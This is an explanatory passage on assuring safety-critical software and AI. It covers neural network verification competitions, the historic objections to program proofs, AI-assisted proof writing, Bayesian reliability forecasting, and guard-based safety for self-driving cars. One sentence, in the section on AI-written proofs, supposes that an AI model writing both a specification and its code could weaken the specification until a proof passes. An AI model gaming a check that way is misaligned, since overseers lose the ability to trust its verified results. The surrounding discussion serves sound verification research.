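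This limit applies only to procedures that must be right about every program, so it does not rule out proving a particular program safe. Turing's argument relies on a program designed to defeat the checker. Engineers writing a braking system can instead keep the loops simple, write down each invariant along with the code, and rewrite any part they cannot prove correct. The seL4 developers designed their kernel with verification in mind. A practical tool can also return "unknown", which a cautious engineer will treat as a "no". Some safe programs will then fail the check, and their developers will have to change them.

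### Proofs about trained networks

Nobody writes a trained network so that its behaviour can be proved. But one pass through a typical network is a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and simple functions, with no open-ended loop, so Turing's argument is not the obstacle to a proof.

The most familiar test case is a set of 45 experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn to the left, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This can be proved or disproved because the precondition, "straight ahead and approaching",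 translates into ranges for the five inputs, which form a five-dimensional box, and the postcondition is an inequality between outputs.

A verifier calculates with the whole box at once. Each of the 300 neurons in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. If *x* and *y* each lie between 0 and 1 and a neuron computes 2*x* − *y*, the sum must lie between −1 and 2, so the output lies between 0 and 2. Repeating this layer by layer gives guaranteed limits for the final scores. These limits are often too wide, because the simplest version of the calculation ignores how quantities depend on each other. For example, it would place *x* − *x* between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. The verifier then splits the box and tries again on each piece, until it has proved the property for every piece or found an input that violates it, but in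 bad cases the number of pieces grows very rapidly.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the progress of such tools. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 questions, since it applies four of the properties to all 45 networks and six to one network each. Researchers originally needed between seconds and days for each question, and never finished some. In 2026 three tools answered all 186 within a limit of under two minutes per question. They proved that the desired property held in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

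The overall winner's results on some of the other benchmarks show what makes a network hard to verify:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice meets stated rules | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 160 of 200 |
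| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 18 of 18 |

A network's size matters less than one might expect. Every question about the largest network was solved, although some allowed only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, were much harder, even after the benchmark's designers cut them down to two or three layers. A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but this is weak evidence because the designers had removed the questions with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would probably have avoided a penalty. The organisers also penalised ACT ten times on other benchmarks.

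The verifiers are also programs, and they have faults. The organisers penalised eight of the thirteen tools for at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample. They hope eventually to require proofs that an independent program can check, as Isabelle checks the seL4 proof. Many verifiers also treat the networks' arithmetic as exact, although the computers that run the networks round numbers. A proof that small pixel changes never alter a label does not show that the label is right.

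For a chatbot the main obstacle is the property itself. To prove that it never gives harmful advice, somebody would have to write a postcondition that harmless answers satisfy and harmful ones do not. But the harm in an answer depends on who reads it and what they do next. The same dose of a drug can cure an adult and kill a child. A developer could train a second network to score answers for harm and try to prove that the chatbot never exceeds a certain score. This would at least be a formal statement, but a proof of it would be useful only if the scores matched real harm, and no proof can establish that. (Some researchers would instead define harm within a world model, and others hope that an explanation of a network's internals will make proofs shorter.)

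The competition came closest with a benchmark called safeNLP. Its networks sort sentences into two classes, using data from medical queries and from questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. The designers made variants of a sentence by adding typing errors, changing words and paraphrasing, then turned each variant into a point described by 30 numbers. The task was to determine whether the network puts every point in the smallest box around these variants into the right class. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Even a proof for a box guarantees little about language, because a new paraphrase may fall outside the box and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

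Some useful properties of language models can be stated formally. The calculation of the next word from a model's weights and the text so far is a well-defined mathematical function. The software that runs models for many customers takes many shortcuts to compute this function quickly. Donaldson's Keystone project aims to prove that the software still computes the right function. However, verified software will still give bad advice if the weights lead to it.

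### Objections from 1979 and 1988

The most famous attack on program proof predates all of these systems. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, restated it, generalised it and used the result elsewhere without trouble. This takes time, and Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. Proofs about programs are long, shallow and dull. Nobody would read 20,000 lines of proof about a 300-line program, so De Millo and colleagues concluded that nobody could ever have confidence in such a proof.

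Proof assistants largely answer this argument. Nobody has to read all of the seL4 proof, because people need to trust only the small part of Isabelle that applies the rules of logic, and a separate small program can check its work. The social process still matters, but it now concerns the checker and the statement of the theorem. De Millo and colleagues listed among mathematical failures a 1945 attempt on the Riemann hypothesis that was announced in *Time* magazine. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis in November 2026, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines for the proof assistant Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

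De Millo and colleagues also denied that anyone could verify a system large enough to do a real-world task, and seL4 proved them wrong. Some of their other objections have lasted better. They saw no reason why verifying a modified program should be easier than verifying the original, and the person-year that seL4's new feature took gives this some support. They pointed out that people start from informal wishes, so the step from wish to specification must be informal too. Real specifications can be huge, and the payroll of the French national railway had more than 3,000 pay rates, including different ones for uphill and downhill work. They also feared that belief in a proof would lead designers to remove safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, had made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected none.

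James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures. But he argued that a program on a computer is part of a chain of physical causes, and no deduction can guarantee what a physical object will do. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

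Paulson, who created Isabelle, replied that Fetzer's argument defeats only those who think proof makes testing unnecessary. Physicists also prove theorems about idealised models and use them to predict eclipses. The formula for the steel beam likewise describes an ideal beam, and a real one may have a crack. The seL4 developers grant Fetzer's point when they warn that their theorem does not apply if a cosmic ray alters the memory. Fetzer was therefore right that a proof cannot show that a machine will never fail, but it can show that the machine will meet its specification unless the hardware breaks down or another listed assumption is false. This is progress because engineers already knew how to estimate the risk of random breakdowns.

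### Proofs written by AI

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software mainly to the labour of writing proofs by hand, and much less to the limits of the theory. Language models can reduce this labour because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A model proposes a proof, the proof assistant rejects it if any step is wrong, and the model tries again. An invented step wastes computing time but cannot get a false theorem accepted, as long as the checker works. Donaldson spent over a decade trying to make verification practical before turning mainly to testing, and says the great improvement came with the models of late 2025.

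AI assistance has saved a lot of time on individual projects. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes using Claude to produce a 7,800-line proof for a verified compiler in about 96 hours, after a comparable proof by hand had taken several months. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, needed less than a month to produce a 39,000-line proof about the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. The borrow checker enforces rules about how programs may use references to data. Claude did the routine cases and repairs, but according to Lean (2026), new proof strategies still required human insight. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a procedure that has produced checked proofs of more than thirty published algorithms.

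Papers now also report the cost of using AI for such proofs. A verification tool typically divides a proof into *proof obligations*, like the four steps for the division program. In *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026), AI work on one obligation cost an average of 36 cents on one benchmark and $1.03 on another, plus 12 and 17 cents respectively for preparation. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports success rates of up to 100 per cent on two of its five benchmarks. Theorems from a real kernel are harder, and the system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark from the seL4 kernel.

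The largest of these efforts concerns xv6, a small operating-system kernel written for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) describes many copies of Claude working on the project in parallel and sharing their results. The project has 1.6 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, about eight times as many as the original seL4 development. AI-written proofs may be longer than they need to be, so the line count measures how much proof AI can now write but not how much the theorem covers.

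If AI can repair proofs whenever the code changes, as Donaldson thinks increasingly likely, a new feature need no longer take a person-year of work, which weakens the objection about modified programs. AI helps less with fully automatic verification, because a better language model does not reduce the number of states that a system can be in. Making proofs easier to produce also does not make the specification correct.

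An incorrect program can be proved to meet its specification if the specification is wrong. If the division program's specification omitted the requirement that *r* be less than *b*, the first two lines, which set *q* to 0 and *r* to *a*, would satisfy the postcondition by themselves, since *a* = 0 × *b* + *a*. Any proof assistant would accept a proof of this, and a "verified" program containing only those lines would divide 17 by 5 and give 0 remainder 17. An AI model that writes both the specification and the code could make the same mistake, or could weaken the specification until a proof succeeds. Donaldson therefore recommends that people carefully review specifications and also test them. Testing the division specification on a single example would be enough to reveal the omission.

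The xv6 team has reduced how much people must review. The AI agents write a specification for each function in the kernel, but the team does not fully trust most of these specifications. If one is wrong in a way that conflicts with another part of the kernel, Rocq rejects the proof of the top-level theorem about the whole system. People still have to read that theorem and the definitions it uses, and judge whether it describes what they want the kernel to do.

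## The view that understanding the design supports a prediction

Even after a team proves that a program meets its specification, some doubt remains, because the specification or one of the listed assumptions may be wrong. A proof also gives no failure rate. A group of reliability researchers, many of them at City, University of London, have tried to quantify this doubt and work out what it implies about future failures. They include Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, and John Rushby of SRI International in California. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call this approach the *dependability perspective*. Engineers study a system's design, and how its makers built and checked it, until they are confident that it contains no critical faults. They then combine this confidence with a feasible amount of testing to forecast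 future failures.

The approach relies on the fact that, unlike steel, a program with no faults never fails, however long it runs. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, count only faults that could breach a safety requirement, so a program with a misspelt menu can still be fault-free. They think that developers of simple products sometimes produce such programs. Nobody can be certain that a particular program is fault-free, but a high probability may be enough.

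### Two formulas

Let *p* be the probability that a system has no critical fault, and *q* the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen demand if it does have one. (In the discussion of testing, *p* was a failure probability.) A fault-free system never fails, so only the faulty case adds to the risk:

P(failure on one demand) = *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × *q* = (1 − *p*)*q*

In Rushby's nuclear example, *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.01, so the result is (1 − 0.9) × 0.01, or one failure in a thousand demands. By the 3/*n* rule, it takes 3,000 tests without a failure to show this directly, but only 300 to show one failure in a hundred demands.

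Testers could in principle measure the probability *q* by counting, whereas the probability *p* expresses a belief about one particular program. Rushby suggests a way to read *p* as a frequency too, as the fraction of fault-free systems among all those that the same kind of development process would produce for the same requirements.

The second formula gives the chance of getting through *n* demands in a row. A fault-free system certainly does so, and a faulty one does so with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ if the demands are independent:

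P(no failure in *n* demands) = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The first term does not depend on *n*, and the second shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the chance of survival never falls below *p*. The table compares the system above with one that certainly has a fault and fails on one demand in a thousand.

| Demands | Chance of no failure if *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.01 | Chance of no failure if the system certainly fails once per thousand demands |
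|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 90.0% | 0.005% |

Both systems have the same failure probability on the first demand. They differ on later demands because the doubt about the first system concerns a fixed but unknown fact, like the result of a covered coin toss, which new demands do not change. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands in its life. To be 90 per cent sure of no accident, an assessor could either show that the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, which would take about 300,000 tests without a failure, or justify a *p* of 0.9.

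The same idea helps when a simple system backs up a complicated one. Suppose channel A does the normal work and fails dangerously on one demand in a thousand, while channel B only has to bring the plant to a safe state. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that the probability that both channels fail is at most A's failure probability times the probability that B has a fault. This calculation is better justified than multiplying the failure probabilities of two separately written versions, which Knight and Leveson's experiment undermined. Such versions tend to fail together because the same inputs are hard for both, but whether B has a fault does not change from one input to the next.

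An assessor's doubts about the two channels may still have a common source, such as a misread requirement. British nuclear practice does not allow anyone to claim a probability below one in 100,000 for such shared causes. If A's failure probability and the probability that B is faulty are both one in 1,000, their product is one in a million. Adding the minimum of one in 100,000 for shared causes gives a total of about 1.1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the shared causes.

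### The worst fault that could have survived the tests

A floor of 90 per cent is not very comforting if the other 10 per cent is dangerous. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that the public would accept an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of containing a fault that brings down one flight in a hundred. The assessor also needs evidence about *q*, and clean tests can supply it. After *n* clean demands, the chance of surviving *m* more is the chance of surviving all *n* + *m* divided by the chance of surviving the first *n*:

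[*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

The value of *q* is unknown. In Bayesian methods, the assessor usually starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing how strongly they believe in each possible value before seeing the tests. Few assessors can justify a whole distribution, so *conservative Bayesian inference* requires only *p* and assumes the prior that gives the worst forecast. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that this prior puts all the belief about a faulty system on a single value of *q*, so the assessor only has to find the value that minimizes the expression above.

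The most dangerous fault is one that causes failures rarely enough to have got through the tests but often enough to cause one during the period the forecast covers. A fault that causes a failure on every second demand would have shown up in the first few tests, and one that causes a failure once in a trillion demands will not matter.

Suppose that *p* is 0.95, the system has passed 1,000 tests, and the assessor wants a forecast for the next 10,000 demands. The worst value of *q* is then about one in 4,100. A system with such a fault would pass the tests 78 per cent of the time, so passing them raises the probability of no fault only from 95 to 96 per cent. The faulty system would have a 9 per cent chance of surviving the next 10,000 demands. The overall chance of no failure over those demands is therefore 96.4 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby summarise this result by saying that a system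 with a high *p* and a clean record of *n* demands will probably complete another 10*n* without failure. Under Littlewood's rule for an assessor who knows nothing about the design, the same record would give only a 1-in-11 chance of lasting that long.

However, the tests contributed very little to the 96.4 per cent. The assessor was already at least 95 per cent sure before running them, and they only reduced the chance of a failure from at most 5 per cent to at most 3.6 per cent. The rows below, from a table in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), show that tests contribute more to shorter forecasts.

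| Length of the forecast compared with the clean record | *p* needed for a 90% chance of no failure | *p* needed for 95% | *p* needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as long | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Equally long | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 times as long | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 times as long | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 times as long | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Someone who is only half convinced that a system is fault-free can therefore be 95 per cent sure that it will run without failure for another fifth as long as its record. For a forecast a hundred times as long as the record, *p*, the initial confidence that the system is fault-free, must be almost as high as the resulting confidence in the forecast. Bishop and colleagues point this out, and add that their reasoning "does not create evidence out of thin air".

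Strigini and Povyakalo compared the worst-case forecast with the forecast from a prior that treats every value of *q* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. An assessor might choose this prior because it seems cautious, but its forecast is far more optimistic. The prior implies that a faulty system will fail on half of all demands on average. Such a system would almost never pass even ten tests, so a run of tests without failures makes the assessor nearly certain that there is no fault. In the example above, this prior puts the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 demands at about one in 21,000, over 700 times lower than the worst case. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, have since worked out worst-case forecasts for more general sets of priors.

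### Certifying an aircraft in stages

Rushby concedes that no credible values of *p* and *q* multiply to one in a billion per hour. Even if regulators were 99.9 per cent sure that an aircraft's software had no critical fault, *q* would have to be one in a million per hour. Testers would need three million hours without a failure, or about 342 years, to show that.

He therefore went back to the underlying requirement that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the whole life of all aircraft of one type. That life may be 100 million to a billion flights, so the second formula applies, and a *p* of 0.9 seems to be enough however large the fleet becomes. But if regulators approve ten types with a *p* of 0.9 each, they should expect one to have a critical fault. They also need some assurance that aircraft of a faulty type will not crash before somebody finds the fault.

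Flight tests provide only about a thousand flights, far too few to forecast a billion. Rushby therefore forecasts only the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. Ten aircraft that each make five flights a day would make about 9,000 flights in that time, less than ten times the number of test flights. If nothing goes wrong, the record grows to 10,000 flights and supports a forecast of another 100,000 for a larger fleet. Five or six steps of this size would cover the whole life of the type, and real fleets grow more slowly, which makes each forecast easier. Bloomfield and Rushby call this *bootstrapping* and give a similar example in which 10,000 hours of testing support a forecast for the first 100,000 hours of service.

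Bishop and colleagues worked out how fast a fleet may grow. Suppose that *p* is about 0.92 and the operator wants to be 95 per cent sure of no accident, so that a forecast can cover five times as much use as the record. With a constant number of vehicles, two clean months support a forecast for the next ten. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time, and the forecast period is √(5 + 1) − 1, or about 1.45, times the period already elapsed. After five years, the forecast extends 7.2 years ahead. If the factory then quadruples its output, the forecast period immediately drops to 4.5 years and does not recover until the eighth year.

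The scheme also needs a plan for failures. A single failure proves the system was not fault-free, so *p* drops to zero and the forecast no longer holds. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as realistic, since operators who find a serious design fault in a supposedly faultless product usually withdraw it, repair it and start a new assessment. Aviation has such a procedure, in which airlines report incidents, investigators look for the cause, and the FAA orders repairs or, in extreme cases, grounds the fleet. Rushby cites a model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

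Rushby believes this was the first plausible statistical explanation of why aircraft certification works. It shows how the safety record could be good even if regulators had far less than 99.9999999 per cent confidence. But he fitted the explanation to a record that was already known. Certifiers never estimated *p* for the airliners they approved, and the record is also compatible with other explanations, such as safeguards that kept most software faults from causing a crash.

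### Where the prior confidence comes from

The prediction now depends on *p*, and Strigini and Povyakalo describe two ways to justify its value. A firm may have used the same process to build a series of similar products that all turned out well. Or it may know from experience what share of faults its checks catch. For example, if a team expects an average of two critical faults before checking, and its checks catch 95 per cent of them, an average of 0.1 faults remains. If faults occur independently, the chance that none remain is e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent.

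Both routes require facts that are hard to obtain. People know only that an earlier product ran for a long time without trouble, not that it was fault-free, and the new product may differ from earlier ones in some important way. Strigini and Povyakalo avoid the first difficulty by replacing "no faults" with a failure probability so low that it hardly matters over the forecast period. They acknowledge that evidence about how well development methods work is not widely available, and expect the approach to suit organisations that keep good records of their own.

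Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, tried to derive *p* by worst-case reasoning from clean tests, the quality of the development process and formal proofs. The results were sometimes very conservative, though Zhao thought regulators could still use them as a warning about claims with less rigorous support. This is awkward for the school, because assessors who treat *p* as cautiously as they treat *q* may get a low value for *p*.

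The alternative is to ask an expert. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products in a career and almost never learns their true failure probability. This was their reason for not asking experts to describe *q*, but it also applies to *p*. An expert who says "95 per cent" has probably never been able to check whether 19 in 20 such judgements were right.

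When Sizewell B, the British nuclear power station, was being licensed, its designers originally wanted the main protection software to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in this figure. The regulators accepted one in 1,000 instead, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler hardware backup. Later statistical testing supported the weaker figure. Some people in the discussions seem to have reasoned that fairly high confidence in the stronger claim allowed them to treat the weaker one as certain.

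Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues checked this kind of reasoning. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, but has no idea how often it fails otherwise. In the worst case, it would then fail on every demand. The overall failure probability is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1, or about one in a hundred, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent of doubt. That is ten times the supposedly safe figure of one in a thousand.

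Milder assumptions than certain failure lead to much the same conclusion. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) took a claim of one accident in a billion demands, held with 99 per cent confidence, and supposed that the rate could be no worse than one in a thousand if the claim was wrong. The resulting upper bound is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Claiming a lower rate with the same confidence would not help. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators approved and then grounded in 2019, as an example of how carefully argued safety claims can be badly wrong.

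Strigini (2025) suggested in workshop slides that assessors should prepare backup claims. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is one in ten million, and the rate is one in a hundred if that claim is wrong, the overall rate is about one in a thousand. If separate evidence makes the assessor 90 per cent confident that the rate is at most one in 10,000 even if the first claim is wrong, the overall rate falls to about 1.1 in 10,000, roughly a ninth of the earlier figure.

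### The people who go first

Philip Koopman, an American engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, objects to stepwise forecasting. In the summary of a talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argued that using accident-free testing to justify more testing exposes other road users to undue risk. A car with a deadly fault will often drive its first few thousand miles without incident, and the developer will then put more of these cars on the road. He made the same criticism of phased releases of new software.

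Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman is right about forecasts that rest only on accumulated miles, and they report that he accepts the method when it starts from well-justified prior confidence. According to the summary of his talk, however, Koopman also criticises "probably perfect" bootstrapping, which seems to include their method. He would apply the stepwise approach to the safety case instead of vehicle testing. The two sides may be closer than this suggests, since Bloomfield and Rushby would also use a good safety case to justify *p*. They would still disagree about how far to trust the resulting number.

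Bloomfield and Rushby accept that early users bear more risk. Under the worst-case formula, if *p* is 0.95 and the record is 1,000 clean flights, the chance of a catastrophe on the next flight could be as high as one in 53,000. After a million clean flights, the limit is one in 53 million, so someone on an early flight may be accepting a thousand times the risk of someone who waits. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical because the early risk is already tolerable and later experience only lowers the estimate. Their argument is reasonable if regulators set the tolerable level first and don't allow operation to begin when the worst case exceeds it. It is less convincing for pedestrians, who did not choose to take part, and it fails if *p* was too high to begin with.

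The method also assumes that the system and its use stay the same. Les Chambers, a systems engineer, objected on a mailing list that he had never met a complex system that remained static, and that every change to a line of code or a network parameter invalidates claims based on past hours (Chambers, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Earlier in the same discussion, Strigini had agreed with Koopman that this assumption is normally wrong. He thought the calculation was still useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

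Researchers have extended the method to changing systems, with modest results. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work that reuses an old version's record, assuming the new version is an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle moved to easier driving conditions. In its example, an assessor begins with 80 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below a strict limit. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, confidence is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it only to about 89.9 per cent, and more scenarios from the old conditions would barely raise it further.

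A very long run of successful tests can count against a system if the tests may not be independent, because the run may suggest that they keep repeating much the same thing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that this can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence in a system that certainly has some chance of failing. It does not happen if the assessor thinks the system may be fault-free, as in the paper's example of a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70 per cent sure contains no faults.

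### When nobody designed the behaviour

Bloomfield and Rushby do not think anyone can currently justify *p* for a component that uses machine learning. In older systems, engineers gain confidence by explaining why the design meets its requirements in all circumstances. They cannot do this for a neural network, because its workings come from trial and error and remain opaque. They also have no strong method to guarantee that a network that does well on its training examples will do well on similar ones. Without *p*, an assessor cannot make the tenfold forecast and can expect only even odds of repeating the clean record. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore put as little trust as possible in the learned component and surround it with simpler guards.

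Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with what they call the *trustworthiness perspective*, whose supporters try to justify confidence in the learned component itself. These developers choose training data to cover the known hazards, fine-tune the model, build in restrictions and examine the result with automated tools. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the developers often underestimate the possible harm and the level of confidence needed, but they think the approach has merit when done well. They describe a spectrum of positions on how much credit the learned component deserves.

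Pure dependability is often impossible in any case. A guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians must know where the pedestrians are, and at present this usually takes another learned component. The assessor then has to give that component some credit or keep the car off ordinary roads. (Bloomfield and Rushby mention a shuttle bus on its own isolated track as a design that avoids the problem.)

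The required level of safety matters too. Bloomfield and Rushby associate weak assurance with about one failure in a thousand, modest assurance with one in a million and strong assurance with one in a billion, and suggest one in a trillion for risks to human existence, though they call these allocations speculative. They think testing and experience, with some analysis, can make a plausible case at modest levels. Waymo's record supports the trustworthiness view to this extent, since its cars, which depend on learned components, have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but it does not show that the company could have justified a high *p* in advance.

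Some members of the dependability school have moved part of the way along the spectrum. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini did not expect anyone to be very confident that a self-driving car for ordinary roads is fault-free, so they considered a weaker belief, based on simulations, track tests and experience with similar systems, that there is an 80 per cent chance its accident rate is at most one in 100 million kilometres. If the developer wants a 90 per cent chance of no accident, this belief supports forecasts three times as long as the distance already driven without one, but only for about the first million kilometres. Beyond that, even the low accident rate they assumed starts to add noticeably to the risk.

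The 80 per cent figure also needs a justification. A developer could look for one in its track record by counting how many earlier models passed the same checks and how many of those later caused accidents. Strigini and Povyakalo proposed this approach for ordinary software. It would work only if the new model resembled the old ones closely enough, which is hard to argue when the developer has changed the training data, network size and training method.

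## The view that safety can be calculated from a model of the world

Even if nobody can explain how a learned component chooses its actions, engineers can sometimes calculate what those actions will do. A car's stopping distance depends on its speed, its brakes and the road, whatever software is driving. Safety engineers such as Bloomfield and Rushby use such calculations in a *guard*, a simpler, well-understood component that checks another component's outputs and blocks unsafe ones. A newer proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, would extend the same reasoning to systems that give medical advice or screen orders for DNA. In both approaches, engineers describe the system's surroundings mathematically, state what must not happen, and calculate whether an action could cause it.

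### A guard for a car

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes take half a second to begin working and then slow the car by 6 m/s every second. The car covers 10 metres during the delay. The distance it needs after that is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration:

stopping distance = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

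A guard can repeat this calculation every tenth of a second. Suppose the driving software requests an acceleration of 3 m/s². After a tenth of a second at that acceleration, the car would be 2 metres further on, travelling at 20.3 m/s, and would need 44.5 metres to stop. The guard therefore allows the acceleration only if the obstacle is now at least 46.5 metres away. Otherwise, it applies the brakes. The car starts with enough room to stop, and the guard never allows an action that would use up that room, so the car never hits the obstacle. The proof has the same form as the one about the division program, with "the car can still stop" as the loop invariant.

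The guarantee does not depend on how the driving software makes its choices, as long as the software cannot override the guard. The software could be a huge neural network, or it could pick commands at random. Nobody has to drive the car for hundreds of millions of miles first, or justify a probability that the software is free of faults.

The guarantee depends on friction and on the measured distance. If the road is wet and the car can slow by only 3 m/s every second, it needs about 77 metres to stop (10 + 66.7). A guard set for 6 m/s every second would start braking at 43 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). If the sensors overestimate the distance by 10 per cent, an apparent gap of 43.3 metres is really 39.4, and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. If they miss the obstacle altogether, the guard does not brake.

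Engineers can allow for some of this by making cautious assumptions. A guard designed for a wet road would always keep 77 metres clear at this speed, which is inconvenient on a dry day but workable. People are harder to allow for. Suppose a pedestrian can run at 5 m/s in any direction. The car takes 3.8 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, and in that time the pedestrian can cover 19 metres. To allow for this, the guard would have to slow the car whenever anybody stood within about 19 metres of the road ahead, which on a city street is nearly always. Engineers therefore have to design a usable guard on the assumption that most people will not suddenly run into the road, and its guarantee does not cover those who do.

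### The perception problem

Bloomfield and Rushby divide a system's model of the world into two parts. The *domain model* describes how things behave, such as how fast a car can brake. The *local model* describes what is currently where, such as the distance to an obstacle. Engineers can write down a domain model for driving and check it, but a self-driving car has to build its local model from cameras and other sensors, and it usually needs machine learning to interpret their data.

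Some machines avoid this difficulty. An AI-controlled drone may be safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace known as a geofence. Conventional navigation and guidance systems can work out the drone's position and turn it back at the boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system *assuredly guarded*, because its guard uses no machine learning. They do not think a self-driving car on ordinary roads can currently meet this standard. Its guard may apply the laws of motion perfectly and still allow a fatal action because a pedestrian is missing from the local model.

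One reason they give is that perception works backwards, from effects (an image) to causes (the objects that produced it). Different scenes can produce similar images, and researchers have found that small stickers on a traffic sign can make a network misread it. Another difficulty is combining the results from several sensors. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar, which measures distances with laser light, then switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times before settling on "bicycle", then "unknown", then "bicycle" again. Because the classification kept changing, the software never determined where she was heading. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 112 metres in 5.6 seconds, more than twice the stopping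 distance on a dry road. A guard would have had plenty of time to act if it had received a steady report that something was in the way.

Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers now use better methods of combining sensors, but add that nobody knows how to provide assurance for these methods either. They suggest several ways to rely less on perception.

The simplest option is to give the guard a cruder local model. Automatic emergency braking, for example, can use radar that detects an obstruction without identifying it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, consider strong assurance feasible for such a system under narrow conditions, such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". But cars have many other kinds of accident. One study sorted human drivers' crashes into 37 categories, and in tests by the American Automobile Association, current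 emergency braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. Sudden braking can also cause a crash from behind, and a guard that brakes for every harmless object would soon annoy passengers.

*Layered protection* makes these emergency stops rarer. Nuclear power stations commonly have an operational control system, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits while it continues to run, and a shutdown system as a last resort. A car could have a similar middle layer with its own machine-learned perception. Suppose the main software classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. Without the middle layer, the emergency system would detect an obstruction at the last moment and brake hard. The middle layer could move the car into another lane well before that, without needing to identify the object.

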